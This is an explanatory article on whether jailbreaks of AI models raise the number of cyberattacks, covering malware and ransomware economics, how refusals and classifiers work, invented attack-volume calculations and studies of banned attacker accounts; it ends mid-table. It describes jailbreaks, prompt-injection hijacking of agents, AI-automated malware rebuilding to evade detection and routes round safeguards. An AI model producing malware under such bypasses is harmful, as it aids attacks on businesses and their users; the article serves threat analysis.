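# Jailbreaks, AI-written malware and the number of cyberattacks

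## What malware, refusals and jailbreaks are

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs, including malicious software (malware). The companies that run the best-known models train them to refuse requests for malware. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. As models have become better at programming, concern has grown that they could make cyberattacks more frequent and more severe, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by an international group of experts. Jailbreaks add to that concern because they would let people get help that the companies meant to refuse them. How much difference this makes depends on what part malware plays in an attack and where else criminals can get it.

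### Malware and its kinds

Malware is software written to damage, spy on, lock or take control of a computer without its owner's consent. The glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, similarly defines it as software "intended to perform an unauthorized process" that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system. Both definitions depend on purpose and permission, so a program that an intruder uses to control a distant machine is malware, even though a company's support staff may use a nearly identical program that is not.

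Specialists classify malware by its purpose. Ransomware locks victims out of their data, usually by encrypting it, and demands payment for its return. Password stealers, or infostealers, collect the passwords, card details and login cookies that web browsers store. A malicious remote-access tool, often called a remote access trojan, poses as an ordinary program while giving an operator control of someone else's machine. Rutgers University's course notes, *What Malware Is*, also list wipers, which permanently destroy data, and worms, which copy themselves from one system to another.

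A loader gathers basic facts about the machine it has reached and then loads other malware onto it. It does little harm by itself. Criminals use loaders to decide whether a victim is worth further effort, according to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency (NCA). Some programs both load other malware and steal passwords. Loaders supplied large numbers of victims when ransomware first grew, but by 2023 stolen passwords and unpatched devices had become easier ways in.

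### The stages of a ransomware attack

The NCSC and NCA break a ransomware attack into functions that run from the first contact with a victim to the laundering of the payment. In simplified form they look like this:

| Stage | What the attackers do | Part that malware plays |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Look for unpatched devices, try weak or stolen passwords, or send deceptive emails | Some: stealers and loaders provide part of the access |
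| Choosing a victim | Work out which of the many ways in lead to a business, and what that business could pay | Little |
| Taking over the network | Extend control from the first machine to the rest, largely with tools made for administrators and security testers | Little |
| Stealing data | Copy files whose publication would hurt the victim | Some |
| Locking systems | Encrypt files and delete local backups | Central: this is the ransomware itself |
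| Extortion | Negotiate, and threaten to publish the stolen files | None |
| Laundering | Pass the cryptocurrency through a series of exchanges and turn it into ordinary money | None |

Most attackers do not set out to hit a particular organisation. They collect access in bulk and choose victims later. Initial access brokers do much of the sorting. They check that a stolen login works, estimate the victim's size and value from company records, and resell the access for thousands of dollars. Getting in does not usually take great skill. The NCSC and NCA attribute most ransomware incidents to unpatched devices, poor passwords and missing second login checks.

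An extortion attack can succeed without ransomware. Some groups skip locking the victim's files and only steal data and threaten to publish it. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found in *IOCTA 2026* (2026), its assessment of online crime, that many victims have become more willing to pay to prevent publication, while businesses have generally prepared better for losing files.

Failures in the stages that involve no code can also stop a criminal group. Conti, one of the largest ransomware operations of its time, paid salaries to most of its operators. Its leader appears to have left in early 2022 with most of the money, and the people who remained could not pay wages and had to disband for a time. The NCA traced about $95 million to a cryptocurrency wallet associated with the leader.

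Analysts who need to break an attack down further use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Each technique has a fixed label, so researchers can use the same terms to compare attacks or to record which parts of an attack an AI system helped with.

### Cybercrime as a service

Criminals can buy or rent almost all of these stages from others, a trade known as cybercrime as a service. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of how the cybercrime underground uses AI, traces the trade's origins. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small population of fairly skilled enthusiasts built their own tools and broke into networks with them. The World Wide Web then brought in many newcomers, known on the forums as "skids", who ran other people's tools with little idea of how they worked.

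Those tools were hard to use, so a second market developed for help with configuring them. Sellers later found it more profitable to combine the tool and the help into a single paid service. From the 2000s onwards, the work split into separate industries. Some groups specialised in break-ins, while others rented out networks of infected computers. Some forms of cybercrime came to need only a few poorly paid workers with almost no technical skill, and most cybercrime still relies on ready-made material.

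Ransomware developed in the same way. Under ransomware as a service, an operator supplies the malware, a web portal for customising it, a channel for negotiating with victims and a site for publishing stolen files. A customer, called an affiliate, gains access to the victim's network and carries out the attack, and the two split the ransom. Under British law they commit different offences, because the Computer Misuse Act covers writing and selling ransomware in one section and using it in others.

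Criminals who want their own ransomware can buy the source code. The NCSC and NCA cite one ransomware family whose code a seller listed for $2,000, and leaks have made the code of others, including Conti, free to anyone. These buyers tend to be small, less skilled groups, and they are less likely to extract large ransoms from big companies. They get working ransomware but not the contacts that more profitable arrangements depend on.

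Competition among sellers has since improved the terms for affiliates. Operators used to keep about 45% of each ransom, according to the NCSC and NCA. In 2025, affiliates of Qilin, a dominant brand that year, kept 80 to 85%, according to Europol. Europol also counted more than 120 active ransomware brands. Some groups recruit selectively or admit no outsiders, but the public programmes accept almost anyone who signs up. LockBit, a well-known brand trying to recover from a police takedown, offered its newest version for about $500. Long before chatbots could write malware, people who could not program could obtain it if they had some money and could find the sellers.

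### How models come to refuse

A refusal is when a model declines to do what a user asks, in this case to write or improve malware. Models learn to refuse through training. A developer first trains a model on a large amount of text, including code, and the model learns to program in the process. The developer then trains it further using human feedback. People write examples of good answers and rate the model's own attempts, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated highly. If raters prefer a refusal to working ransomware, the model becomes likely to refuse. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they devise attacks on their own model and train it to withstand them.

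None of this deletes what the model has learned. To do that, developers have to filter harmful material out of the training data or try to make a finished model "unlearn" it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes unlearning as hard to do robustly. Malware is an especially difficult case because writing it takes mostly the same skills as writing other software. A model that refuses to produce ransomware usually still has the skills to produce it, which is why a jailbreak can work.

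Trained refusals are one kind of safeguard, meaning any measure a provider uses against misuse. Others include filters on requests and answers, monitoring and account bans. Many of the filters are classifiers. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes its classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when a user requests a restricted task or when the main model produces a harmful answer. When its biology classifier is triggered, Anthropic sends the request to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that cybersecurity requests may also go to a different model if they look suspicious to automated detection.

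The filters work separately from the model's trained refusals. OpenAI removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol for some vetted security professionals, but the model still refuses some of their requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Another access tier offers a model that OpenAI has adapted to refuse less.

Providers make such exceptions because defenders need much of the same help as attackers. IT Brief New Zealand reported in 2026 that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its Claude Fable 5 model into four groups. Anthropic prohibits some uses, such as developing malware, and treats others as benign. Between these are dual uses, which can help attackers or defenders and which Anthropic divides into high-risk and low-risk. For its Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic blocks ransomware code by default because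 it sees little or no legitimate defensive use for it. Security professionals cannot get that block lifted through the ordinary application process, but they can apply for looser filters on high-risk dual-use work such as exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic now grants this access in three tiers. Everyone else can still ask Anthropic's generally available models to find weaknesses in their own code.

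These rules increasingly govern actions as well as answers. A coding agent is a model connected to tools that let it write, run and correct code over many steps. Users of early chatbots had to copy the code out and run it themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a progression from models that completed a few lines of code to models that work alone for hours or even days.

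### What counts as a jailbreak

Some definitions of a jailbreak cover more than input. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* includes changes to a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it responds. NIST has a separate, broader term, *misuse enablement*, for getting round any technical restriction that an AI system's owner places on its use. The narrower sense, which covers only input, is worth keeping because jailbreaks through input and changes to weights have different remedies. A provider that discovers a jailbreak can retrain the model, add a filter or close the user's account, but it can't do any of these things to a copy of the model on somebody else's computer.

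For years, developers have blocked jailbreak methods and jailbreakers have kept finding new ones. Many current models resist most of the older methods, and attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to. One initiative crowd-sourced more than 60,000 attacks that made leading models break their companies' policies, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic invites outside researchers to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and has proposed a scale for scoring the risk a jailbreak poses. A jailbreak can succeed only partly. For example, a user may get past the trained refusal but have a filter stop the answer, or may get one answer and then lose the account.

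People often confuse jailbreaking with other ways of misusing AI, such as running an uncensored model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered to rarely refuse, so its user rarely needs a jailbreak. Developers cannot recall the weights after release, so altered copies can circulate indefinitely.

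A criminal may also pay someone else to get around the refusals. Underground AI services are chatbots that sellers market to criminals as unrestricted, and many of them are mainstream or open-weight models under a new name. Such a service may well use a jailbreak, but the seller finds it, and the buyer only has to type a request.

Attackers can sometimes get harmful code from a model without jailbreaking it. A person who asks for a program that copies folders to a remote server may be setting up a backup or preparing a theft, and the request can read the same either way. When it does, the model has no reason to refuse. Better training against jailbreaks would not prevent this kind of misuse, and a filter strict enough to prevent it would also block a lot of ordinary programming.

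When an attacker hijacks an AI system, the user is the victim. The attacker plants instructions in material that the system will read on the user's behalf, such as an email, and the system may follow them as though the user had given them. NIST (2025) warns that the danger grows with agents, since a hijacked agent can run programs or send private data out of its working environment. Hijackers sometimes use jailbreaking techniques to get their instructions obeyed. But they target the AI system and whatever it can access, while someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to obtain malware intends to use the malware on another computer.

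## The argument that jailbreaks could raise the number of attacks

The case that jailbreaks could lead to more cyberattacks rests on five premises:

1. Attackers want language models to write malicious code.
2. Refusals hold some of these attackers back, and jailbreaks remove that obstacle.
3. The code works.
4. It lets people attack who could not do so before.
5. A lack of such code, or of the skill to write it, was what limited the number of attacks.

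If all five are true, jailbreaks raise attack volume, the number of attacks people attempt in a given period, successful or not.

The premises need to hold for only some attackers. Refusals might stop only a small share of the people who ask for malware, but jailbreaks would still add attacks if some of those people used what they got. The code could also be poor, since someone who can try thousands of targets with almost no effort or expense can still benefit when nearly all the attempts fail. There also seem to be weaknesses left to exploit. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, published in February 2024 by the American think tank that runs the lab, the Atlantic Council, found little evidence that attackers already exploit every weakness available to them.

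Criminals are interested in jailbreaks. A threat analyst at the security company Expel told Axios that users of hacker forums regularly compare models and trade jailbreak techniques (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026). This interest is not evidence that refusals had been preventing attacks.

The easiest premise to overlook is the one about the bottleneck, the step in an attack that limits how many attacks people can carry out. If criminals already have more ransomware than networks to use it on, extra ransomware adds no attacks, however well it works. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework reflects the same reasoning. One of its danger thresholds applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a comparison of AI companies' thresholds by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026).

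### Early statements of the argument

According to DFRLab, AI might make skilled attackers, such as those who work for states, better at espionage, and it might also bring in more attackers. The researchers suspected that organisations would not cope well with "a surge in (perhaps not very sophisticated) attacks". The argument about jailbreaks mostly concerns this surge, in which opportunistic criminals hit more businesses with ransomware and similar schemes.

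The researchers also ran a small experiment in June 2023. Over a week, four people, three of whom had no coding experience, worked through online hacking exercises using either ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, or Google Search. ChatGPT helped them produce simple commands faster. It was less useful for open-ended problems, and one participant spent more than an hour on the wrong approach because of an incorrect answer. Its safeguards often blocked broad questions about breaking in, though participants found ways around them. The experiment was too small, and the model is now too old, to show how much novices gain from AI today. But it did reveal a problem for the argument, because the people who most needed the model's help were poorly equipped to notice its mistakes.

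DFRLab questioned other premises too. It advised policymakers to presume that safeguards do little to reduce a model's risk until developers prove otherwise. If that is right, bypassing them with a jailbreak adds little risk. It also suggested that needing custom ransomware might not stop many opportunistic criminals, because they could already buy it.

Britain's NCSC had published a firmer forecast three weeks earlier. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, dated 24 January 2024, contained the judgement that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. The agency estimated the uplift for three groups of attackers. Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with AI, compared with the same people without it. The NCSC's ratings run from minimal through moderate to "uplift" and then significant uplift:

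| Activity | Most capable states | Other capable states and organised crime | Novices and opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and obtaining passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
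| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC thus expected novices to gain most in deceiving people, and less in malware. In the text accompanying these ratings, however, it judged that any limited uplift in developing malware and exploits would very probably go to attackers who were already capable, which is hard to reconcile with the moderate rating for novices. The forecast of more attacks depended mainly on easier access to accounts and devices, so it only weakly supports the claim that AI-written malware would be what brought novices in.

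In its annual review at the end of that year, the NCSC (2024) wrote that criminals were already "using AI to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks".

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, made getting around safeguards an explicit part of its forecast. The agency expected skilled criminals to get past the safeguards on AI models and commercial security-testing tools, and then to sell AI tools to others as a service. It expected novices to improve, again from a low base, at opportunistic information gathering and disruptive attacks. The prospect of such sales strengthens the argument, because one skilled seller could supply many buyers.

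The 2025 assessment also predicted that cyber threats would become more frequent and more intense by 2027, mostly through improvements to existing methods. In particular, it predicted that attackers would exploit known vulnerabilities more often on systems that their owners had not updated. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the assessment, described it as declassified intelligence, according to Tech Monitor. Intelligence gives the NCSC evidence that academics lack, but it also makes the forecasts hard to check. DFRLab had already noted that the public version of the 2024 assessment did not explain its reasoning in detail.

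In 2025 the NCSC thought it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027. That judgement may already be out of date. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC described a test result as "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The test was not an attack on a real organisation, but forecasts that assumed a skilled person would have to stay involved now need to be reconsidered.

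Some security companies have made bolder claims about newcomers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a "democratization of cybercrime" and argues that unrestricted models give almost anyone with an internet connection abilities once reserved for experts. But Unit 42 also points out that some of these models are purpose-built for crime, not just jailbroken versions of public models, so even if it is right about newcomers, jailbreaks may not be the cause.

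### Attempts, successes and harm

Claims about "more attacks" can refer to several different quantities. Three short formulas separate them:

- attempts = attackers × attempts per attacker
- successful attacks = attempts × chance of success
- harm = successful attacks × damage per attack

Anterola and colleagues use an equivalent formula that combines the number of attackers and their attempts into one annual figure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) keeps all four factors separate. AI can increase harm through any of them.

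When an attack succeeds only if every stage does, Anterola and colleagues calculate its chance of success by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage. In an invented example, an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into a network, a 20% chance of then taking it over, and a 50% chance that the malware works, so the whole attack succeeds 1% of the time. Even perfect malware would raise this only to 2%. If the attacker could already buy malware that works 90% of the time, perfect malware would raise the chance of success only from 1.8% to 2%.

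In a second invented example, 1,000 attackers make 20 attempts each in a year and succeed 1% of the time, which gives 20,000 attempts and 200 successes. Then 1,000 novices with jailbroken models join them. The novices also make 20 attempts each but succeed only 0.2% of the time. Attempts double to 40,000, while successes rise only to 240.

Now suppose that nine in ten of the novices would have used an uncensored model if they had not had a jailbreak. Those 900 people would have attacked anyway, so jailbreaks account only for the other 100:

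| Invented scenario | Attackers | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the novices join | 1,000 | 20,000 | 200 |
| All the novices join | 2,000 | 40,000 | 240 |
| No jailbreaks, but 900 novices use an uncensored model | 1,900 | 38,000 | 236 |
| Difference that jailbreaks make | 100 | 2,000 | 4 |

### Volume and harm

In the example, attempts rise by 100% and successes by 20%. Harm would rise by less than 20% if the novices mostly hit small businesses and did less damage each time, but by more if even one of them shut down a large company. Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from a single attack in 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*).

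Harm can also grow without a rise in the number of attacks. In its 2026 review, the NCSC called it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. That forecast concerns what attackers might hit and how, so it could come true even in a year when the total number of attacks fell.

The formula leaves out the work defenders have to do to detect and block failed attempts. DFRLab expected that a large increase in attempts would make networks considerably more expensive to secure.

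It's also not always obvious which attacks count as successful. Axios reported on an AI-assisted extortion case, known as JadePuffer, in which the attacker had not encrypted the victim's data in a way that allowed recovery. The AI may also have made up the Bitcoin address. An attack like this can destroy a victim's files and earn the attacker nothing, so it would appear in a count of damaged victims but not in a count of ransoms paid.

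### Total and marginal effect

In the example, the total effect of AI is the novices' 20,000 attempts and 40 successes, compared with what would have happened with no AI at all. The marginal effect of jailbreaks is 2,000 attempts and 4 successes, compared with what attackers would have done without jailbreaks.

Anterola and colleagues calculate AI-enabled harm by subtracting a baseline without AI, so their main formula measures the total effect of AI. Measuring the effect of jailbreaks would require a comparison with a world that has the same AI models but no jailbreaks. Attackers in that world could still use uncensored models, buy malware or ask for code that a model has no reason to refuse.

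AI companies also choose different comparisons. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares harm with a situation "without generative AI", while OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do and specify no comparison. OpenAI does consider "marginal risk" elsewhere in its framework, taking into account what other developers do. A model could therefore look dangerous under Google DeepMind's comparison but add little risk compared with models already available.

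How much jailbreaks add depends on what else the novices could have used. If none of them could have found an uncensored model, jailbreaks would account for all 20,000 of their attempts and all 40 of their successes. The effect also depends on how well the uncensored model works. Suppose the 900 novices could have found one, but would have succeeded with it only 0.1% of the time. Without jailbreaks, they would have made the same 18,000 attempts, with 18 successes instead of 36. Jailbreaks would still add only 2,000 attempts, but they would add 22 successes. Even when easy access to uncensored models means that jailbreaks barely change the number of attacks, jailbreaks can still increase harm by making more attacks succeed.

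### New attackers and faster existing ones

Attempts could also double without any newcomers. If the original 1,000 attackers used AI to make 40 attempts each and still succeeded 1% of the time, they would succeed 400 times in 40,000 attempts. That is 200 extra successes, compared with 40 from the novices. Counting only attempts would not distinguish the two cases.

This version of the argument assumes that the time and labour of skilled attackers limit the number of attacks, so it does not depend on AI letting new people attack. Jailbreaks could still raise the number if refusals would otherwise slow skilled attackers down. But these attackers can write or buy code themselves, so a refusal may delay them by only hours, while it would stop a novice altogether.

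The NCSC's recent statements fit this version better than the one about novices. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without fundamentally changing their goals. In November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used agent software originally designed for security testing. The NCSC judged that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but that the agents worked faster, searched more exhaustively and cost little to run at scale.

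The agency attributed the lower costs largely to the wide availability of this software, combined with cheap, capable open models or access to AI services bought from illegal resellers. It did not mention jailbreaks as a cause. Some of these attackers may well have used jailbreaks, but those running open models could have chosen uncensored versions instead.

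## Why attackers ask language models for malicious code

Many attackers want language models to write malicious code, so the first premise holds. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The users of 560 had sought help developing malware. The attackers' reasons matter for the rest of the argument, because a refusal hinders a skilled programmer much less than it hinders a novice.

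Finished malware reveals little about why attackers ask language models for code. In *Spy vs. spy*, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, writes that most of the benefits attackers get from AI cannot be determined from the malware itself. Better evidence comes from AI companies' account records and from chat histories that attackers accidentally exposed.

### Saving time and avoiding detection

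For people who can already write malware, the main benefit of language models is speed. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) describes attackers using AI to fix errors, adapt code to new environments and rewrite it in other programming languages. People still choose the targets and decide when to deploy the malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also reports productivity gains in malware development in the last quarter of 2025.

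Microsoft's main example is Coral Sleet, a North Korean group that uses AI coding tools to write, refine and rewrite parts of its malware. The group produced some new malware by jailbreaking a model. It also used AI agents to create fake company websites, set up servers and test malware quickly. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI as Tradecraft* (2026), an analyst who had tracked the group for about three years said that its methods had been fairly consistent until the previous six months or so. It then began trying new kinds of attack, dropping those that failed and expanding those that worked. The analyst inferred from the group's pace that AI was behind the change. Microsoft also found emojis and conversational comments in the group's code, both of which are common in AI-written programs.

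Another North Korean operation, Jasper Sleet, mostly uses AI for tasks other than writing malware. Its members use false identities to get remote IT jobs at foreign companies. They use AI to write CVs, alter photographs and reply to colleagues, and sometimes to write the ordinary code their employers expect. Real job applicants and employees make the same requests, so a model is unlikely to refuse them. State-linked groups can therefore rely heavily on AI without asking it for any malware.

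The most skilled groups may not have been the quickest to adopt AI. On the podcast, Microsoft's Greg Schlomer said the earliest North Korean adopters included Jasper Sleet, a decentralised operation with thousands of members who are fairly free to choose their own tools. Schlomer suspected more bureaucratic intelligence units had less freedom to experiment. A colleague wondered whether veteran malware authors also resist AI out of pride in skills they spent decades learning, but offered no evidence.

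Attackers also want versions of their malware that security products don't recognise. Many products look for signatures, which are patterns found in earlier samples. When defenders add a signature, the attacker has to change the program, which used to take time and labour. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage group that automated this work. Its AI agents checked whether security products were detecting its malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Anthropic argues that this could, at least in theory, let capable attackers get round detection faster than defenders can update it. The company picked the report's cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such automation is.

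It is mostly experienced attackers who ask for code to save time or to work in an unfamiliar programming language, because they already know how to produce malware some other way. More attackers, including novices, want help avoiding detection. A novice who has bought a malicious program may not know how to change it once security products start blocking it.

### Replacing a programmer or gaining a skill

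Other attackers use a model because they cannot do the programming themselves. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) examines chat histories, configuration files and tools that attackers had left exposed online. The attackers wanted help writing malicious software, scaling up criminal operations and finding vulnerabilities. Some people looking for vulnerabilities appeared to be legitimate researchers, and in other cases Talos could not tell whether they were.

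Novices typically ask language models for malicious code to gain a skill they lack. One person who knew little about programming wanted software that would flood targets with traffic from hijacked devices. They relied on the model for all of the development and already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs. In another case, a junior security tester got a model to write attack tools but repeatedly had to ask how to run them.

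Some people know their criminal trade well and mainly need a programmer. One user in the Talos study ran a bulk email operation and understood how mail providers limit suspicious senders, but had little interest in code. The user's instructions were sometimes as brief as "u need to do it all", and the model chose a design, built it and checked the result. The email platform was not malware, but the user relied on the model much as a malware seller might rely on a hired developer. The model was an imperfect replacement for one, as it spent much of its time fixing problems that its own earlier changes had caused.

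A French-speaking operator in the study had a similar mix of abilities. Talos rated this person novice-to-intermediate at software development but intermediate at running attacks. The operator used AI to turn published research on a vulnerability into a system for stealing passwords and other secrets. The system's target list contained 9,180 internet-connected hosts, and the collected files appeared to come from 54 of them.

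Some attackers take the same motive further and use a language model in place of a whole team. Anthropic's September report describes a French-speaking political activist who worked alone, got inside at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations and built a search engine for stolen personal data. Anthropic argues that AI now does the labour that once gave well-resourced groups an advantage over individuals.

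These cases suggest that the usual division between novices and experienced attackers is too simple. The email operator was new to programming but not to sending unwanted email, and the person with the hijacked televisions already had the devices needed for an attack. Code may be all that people like them lack, whereas a complete beginner would need much more.

Attackers in the Talos study mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The researchers recovered histories from the commercial tools Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Some attackers appeared to be using AI accounts stolen from companies instead of paying. Others moved to uncensored models, one of them after a mainstream model objected.

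The preference for closed models may partly reflect how Talos found its evidence. It looked for the records that cloud-based AI tools leave on a computer, so it was less likely to notice someone who ran an open-weight model in other software. It also studied people careless enough to expose their files. Even in these files, the link between AI and malware was not always clear. One Turkish-speaking attacker, who hijacked other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, used AI throughout the server environment, but the recovered conversations did not show that AI had helped create or deploy the mining tools.

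### What the banned accounts asked for

Guru and colleagues provide firmer numbers. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had identified the accounts, which the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers selected accounts with enough detail for classification, summarised each user's activity and matched it to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations. Some of the most common requests involved preparing an attack:

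| Help sought | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 55% |
| Moving through a breached network | 6.5% |

The categories overlap, and the median account used AI for 16 techniques. "Malware development" is also a loose label. Guru and colleagues' examples of it include custom scripts and automated account management, which may not be malware in the usual sense. The figure of 560 may therefore overstate how many people wanted malware.

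The sample leaves out people Anthropic didn't catch and people it caught but knew little about. It probably underrepresents careful attackers and people who tried one request and left. The 67% is therefore a share of well-documented offenders on one company's models, and it can't be used to estimate how many of the world's attackers want AI-written malware.

A request also doesn't necessarily lead to an attack, since some users may have received code that failed or never used code that worked. The study does not report how often Claude refused, so it can't show how much of this demand the safeguards stopped.

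Most users wanted help with familiar techniques. For its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, Verizon worked with Anthropic to analyse 793 accounts from the first 11 months of the same period. Verizon wanted to know whether AI was helping attackers use rarely used techniques. For each technique, it counted the malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue already known to use it.

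The median was 55 known examples. Of the 9,897 observations of AI-assisted malware in this part of the analysis, fewer than 250 (less than 2.5%) involved techniques with one known example or none.

The analysis provides little information about new techniques, because ATT&CK covers only those that analysts have already documented. Verizon notes that "rare" here does not mean novel. An attacker could also ask for a completely new program that uses a common technique. Such a program might get past a product that looks for signatures, even though defenders understand the technique well.

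Still, the result suggests that few of these users came to the model for secret knowledge. Most wanted help with things that existing malware did. Some may have wanted to save time or have something adapted to their needs, and others may have been novices who didn't know where else to look. Many of them may therefore have had alternatives to the model.

Attackers also wanted help getting into victims' systems. Verizon separately examined 837 observations of this kind. Phishing, which uses deceptive messages to trick people into giving access, made up 44% of them, and exploiting vulnerabilities made up 32%.

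### Skill and the risk score

Guru and colleagues also scored how concerning each account was, from 0 to 100. The score has three parts:

| Part | Maximum points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | The user's intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection, plus other intelligence about the user |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How much the model could help with the requested harm, and how far the interface allowed automation |
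| Impact | 30 | The actual or potential consequences of the AI's help |

They added the parts of the score instead of multiplying them. In an invented example, a user with clear malicious intent has built working malware but has no known victim. The account might get 25 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact, for a total of 50, whereas multiplying would give zero. Guru and colleagues wanted to catch such cases before anyone used the malware. As a result, the score indicates which accounts deserve attention but does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

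Technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports a correlation of only r = 0.28 between skill and the points that remained after removing those for skill, so differences in skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in the other points. It also reports that the least skilled users used almost as many techniques as the most skilled, at about 16 on average compared with 20.

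Anthropic explains the weak correlation by saying that AI can now do technical work for people who could not do it themselves. That is plausible, but the correlation could be weak for other reasons. Claude graded users' skill from their prompts and use of tools, and errors in those grades would make skill look less important than it is. For example, a skilled attacker who writes short, careless prompts might look like a beginner. If the best attackers also avoided getting caught, the sample would cover a narrower range of skill, which would usually weaken the correlation further. Even an accurate correlation would not show that novices succeed nearly as often as experts, because the score does not measure success.

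The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Most of that rise was probably in medium ratings, since Verizon reported that less than 1% of its 793 accounts were rated high or critical. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed. Investigators who can see more of a user's activity may find more reasons to give a higher score, even if users' behavior hasn't changed.

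The researchers also concluded that the number of attackers using AI was growing. Their percentages can't establish that, because the share of risky accounts in a selected sample could rise even if the total number of attackers fell.

### From writing code to working inside networks

Users' requests also changed modestly during the year, though the most common techniques stayed much the same. Observations of users developing tools and other capabilities fell by 12% between the first half and the second, and those of phishing fell by 8.6%. Account discovery (finding the user accounts on a breached system or network) rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%.

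Asking for help moving through a breached network was the clearest sign of a risky account. The 54 users who did so scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of this gap may come from the scoring method, since someone already inside a victim's network is likely to get more points for impact.

More recent cases suggest the shift has continued. In March 2026, Microsoft had not yet seen attackers use agents on a large scale, and it attributed much of the delay to reliability problems. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that attackers were moving to "industrial-scale" use of generative AI. In most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack itself.

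Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes research by the company Gambit Security on three attackers. One of them, a suspected ransomware operator, used Claude Code during intrusions into six organisations in late June 2026. Across the three cases, attackers used AI to write malicious code, manage their infrastructure and pick out valuable business information on victims' networks.

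The first premise describes only part of this demand. A person who wants an agent to search a network for valuable files may never ask it for malware, although the agent may write small programs while doing so. If more attackers work this way, fewer may ask for malware even as they rely more on AI.

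## Whether attackers need jailbreaks

Refusals stop some requests for malicious code, but many attackers can get similar code another way, so the second premise is only partly true. Jailbreaks matter most to people who need the best mainstream models or can't use the alternatives.

Refusals can hinder attackers without stopping them, as happened with UNC795, a Chinese group that Google tracks. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, UNC795 used Google's model, Gemini, several days a week to fix code, do research and build tools for break-ins. Some of this activity triggered Gemini's safety systems, and the model did not produce the prohibited tools, but the group still relied heavily on Gemini at every stage of its attacks. Google disabled the assets linked to the group but did not report whether the attackers got the refused tools somewhere else, so it is hard to judge how much the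 refusals hindered them.

### Five routes to malicious code

Someone who wants malicious code has roughly five options. The entries below are rough judgements, not measurements:

| Route | Cost | Quality | Reliability | Risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken mainstream model | An ordinary subscription, or nothing with a stolen account | The best available | Can fail whenever the provider fixes the jailbreak | High: the provider can inspect requests and close accounts |
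| Uncensored model | Free to download, plus computing power | Some months behind the best | Keeps working indefinitely | Low on the attacker's own computer |
| Underground AI service | Tens of dollars a month | Depends on the model behind it, which the seller may misdescribe | Depends on the seller and the seller's suppliers | Moderate: the seller can see requests, and a provider may too |
| Innocent-looking requests | An ordinary subscription | The best available, but only for code with a legitimate use | Good within that limit | Low for one request, higher for a pattern |
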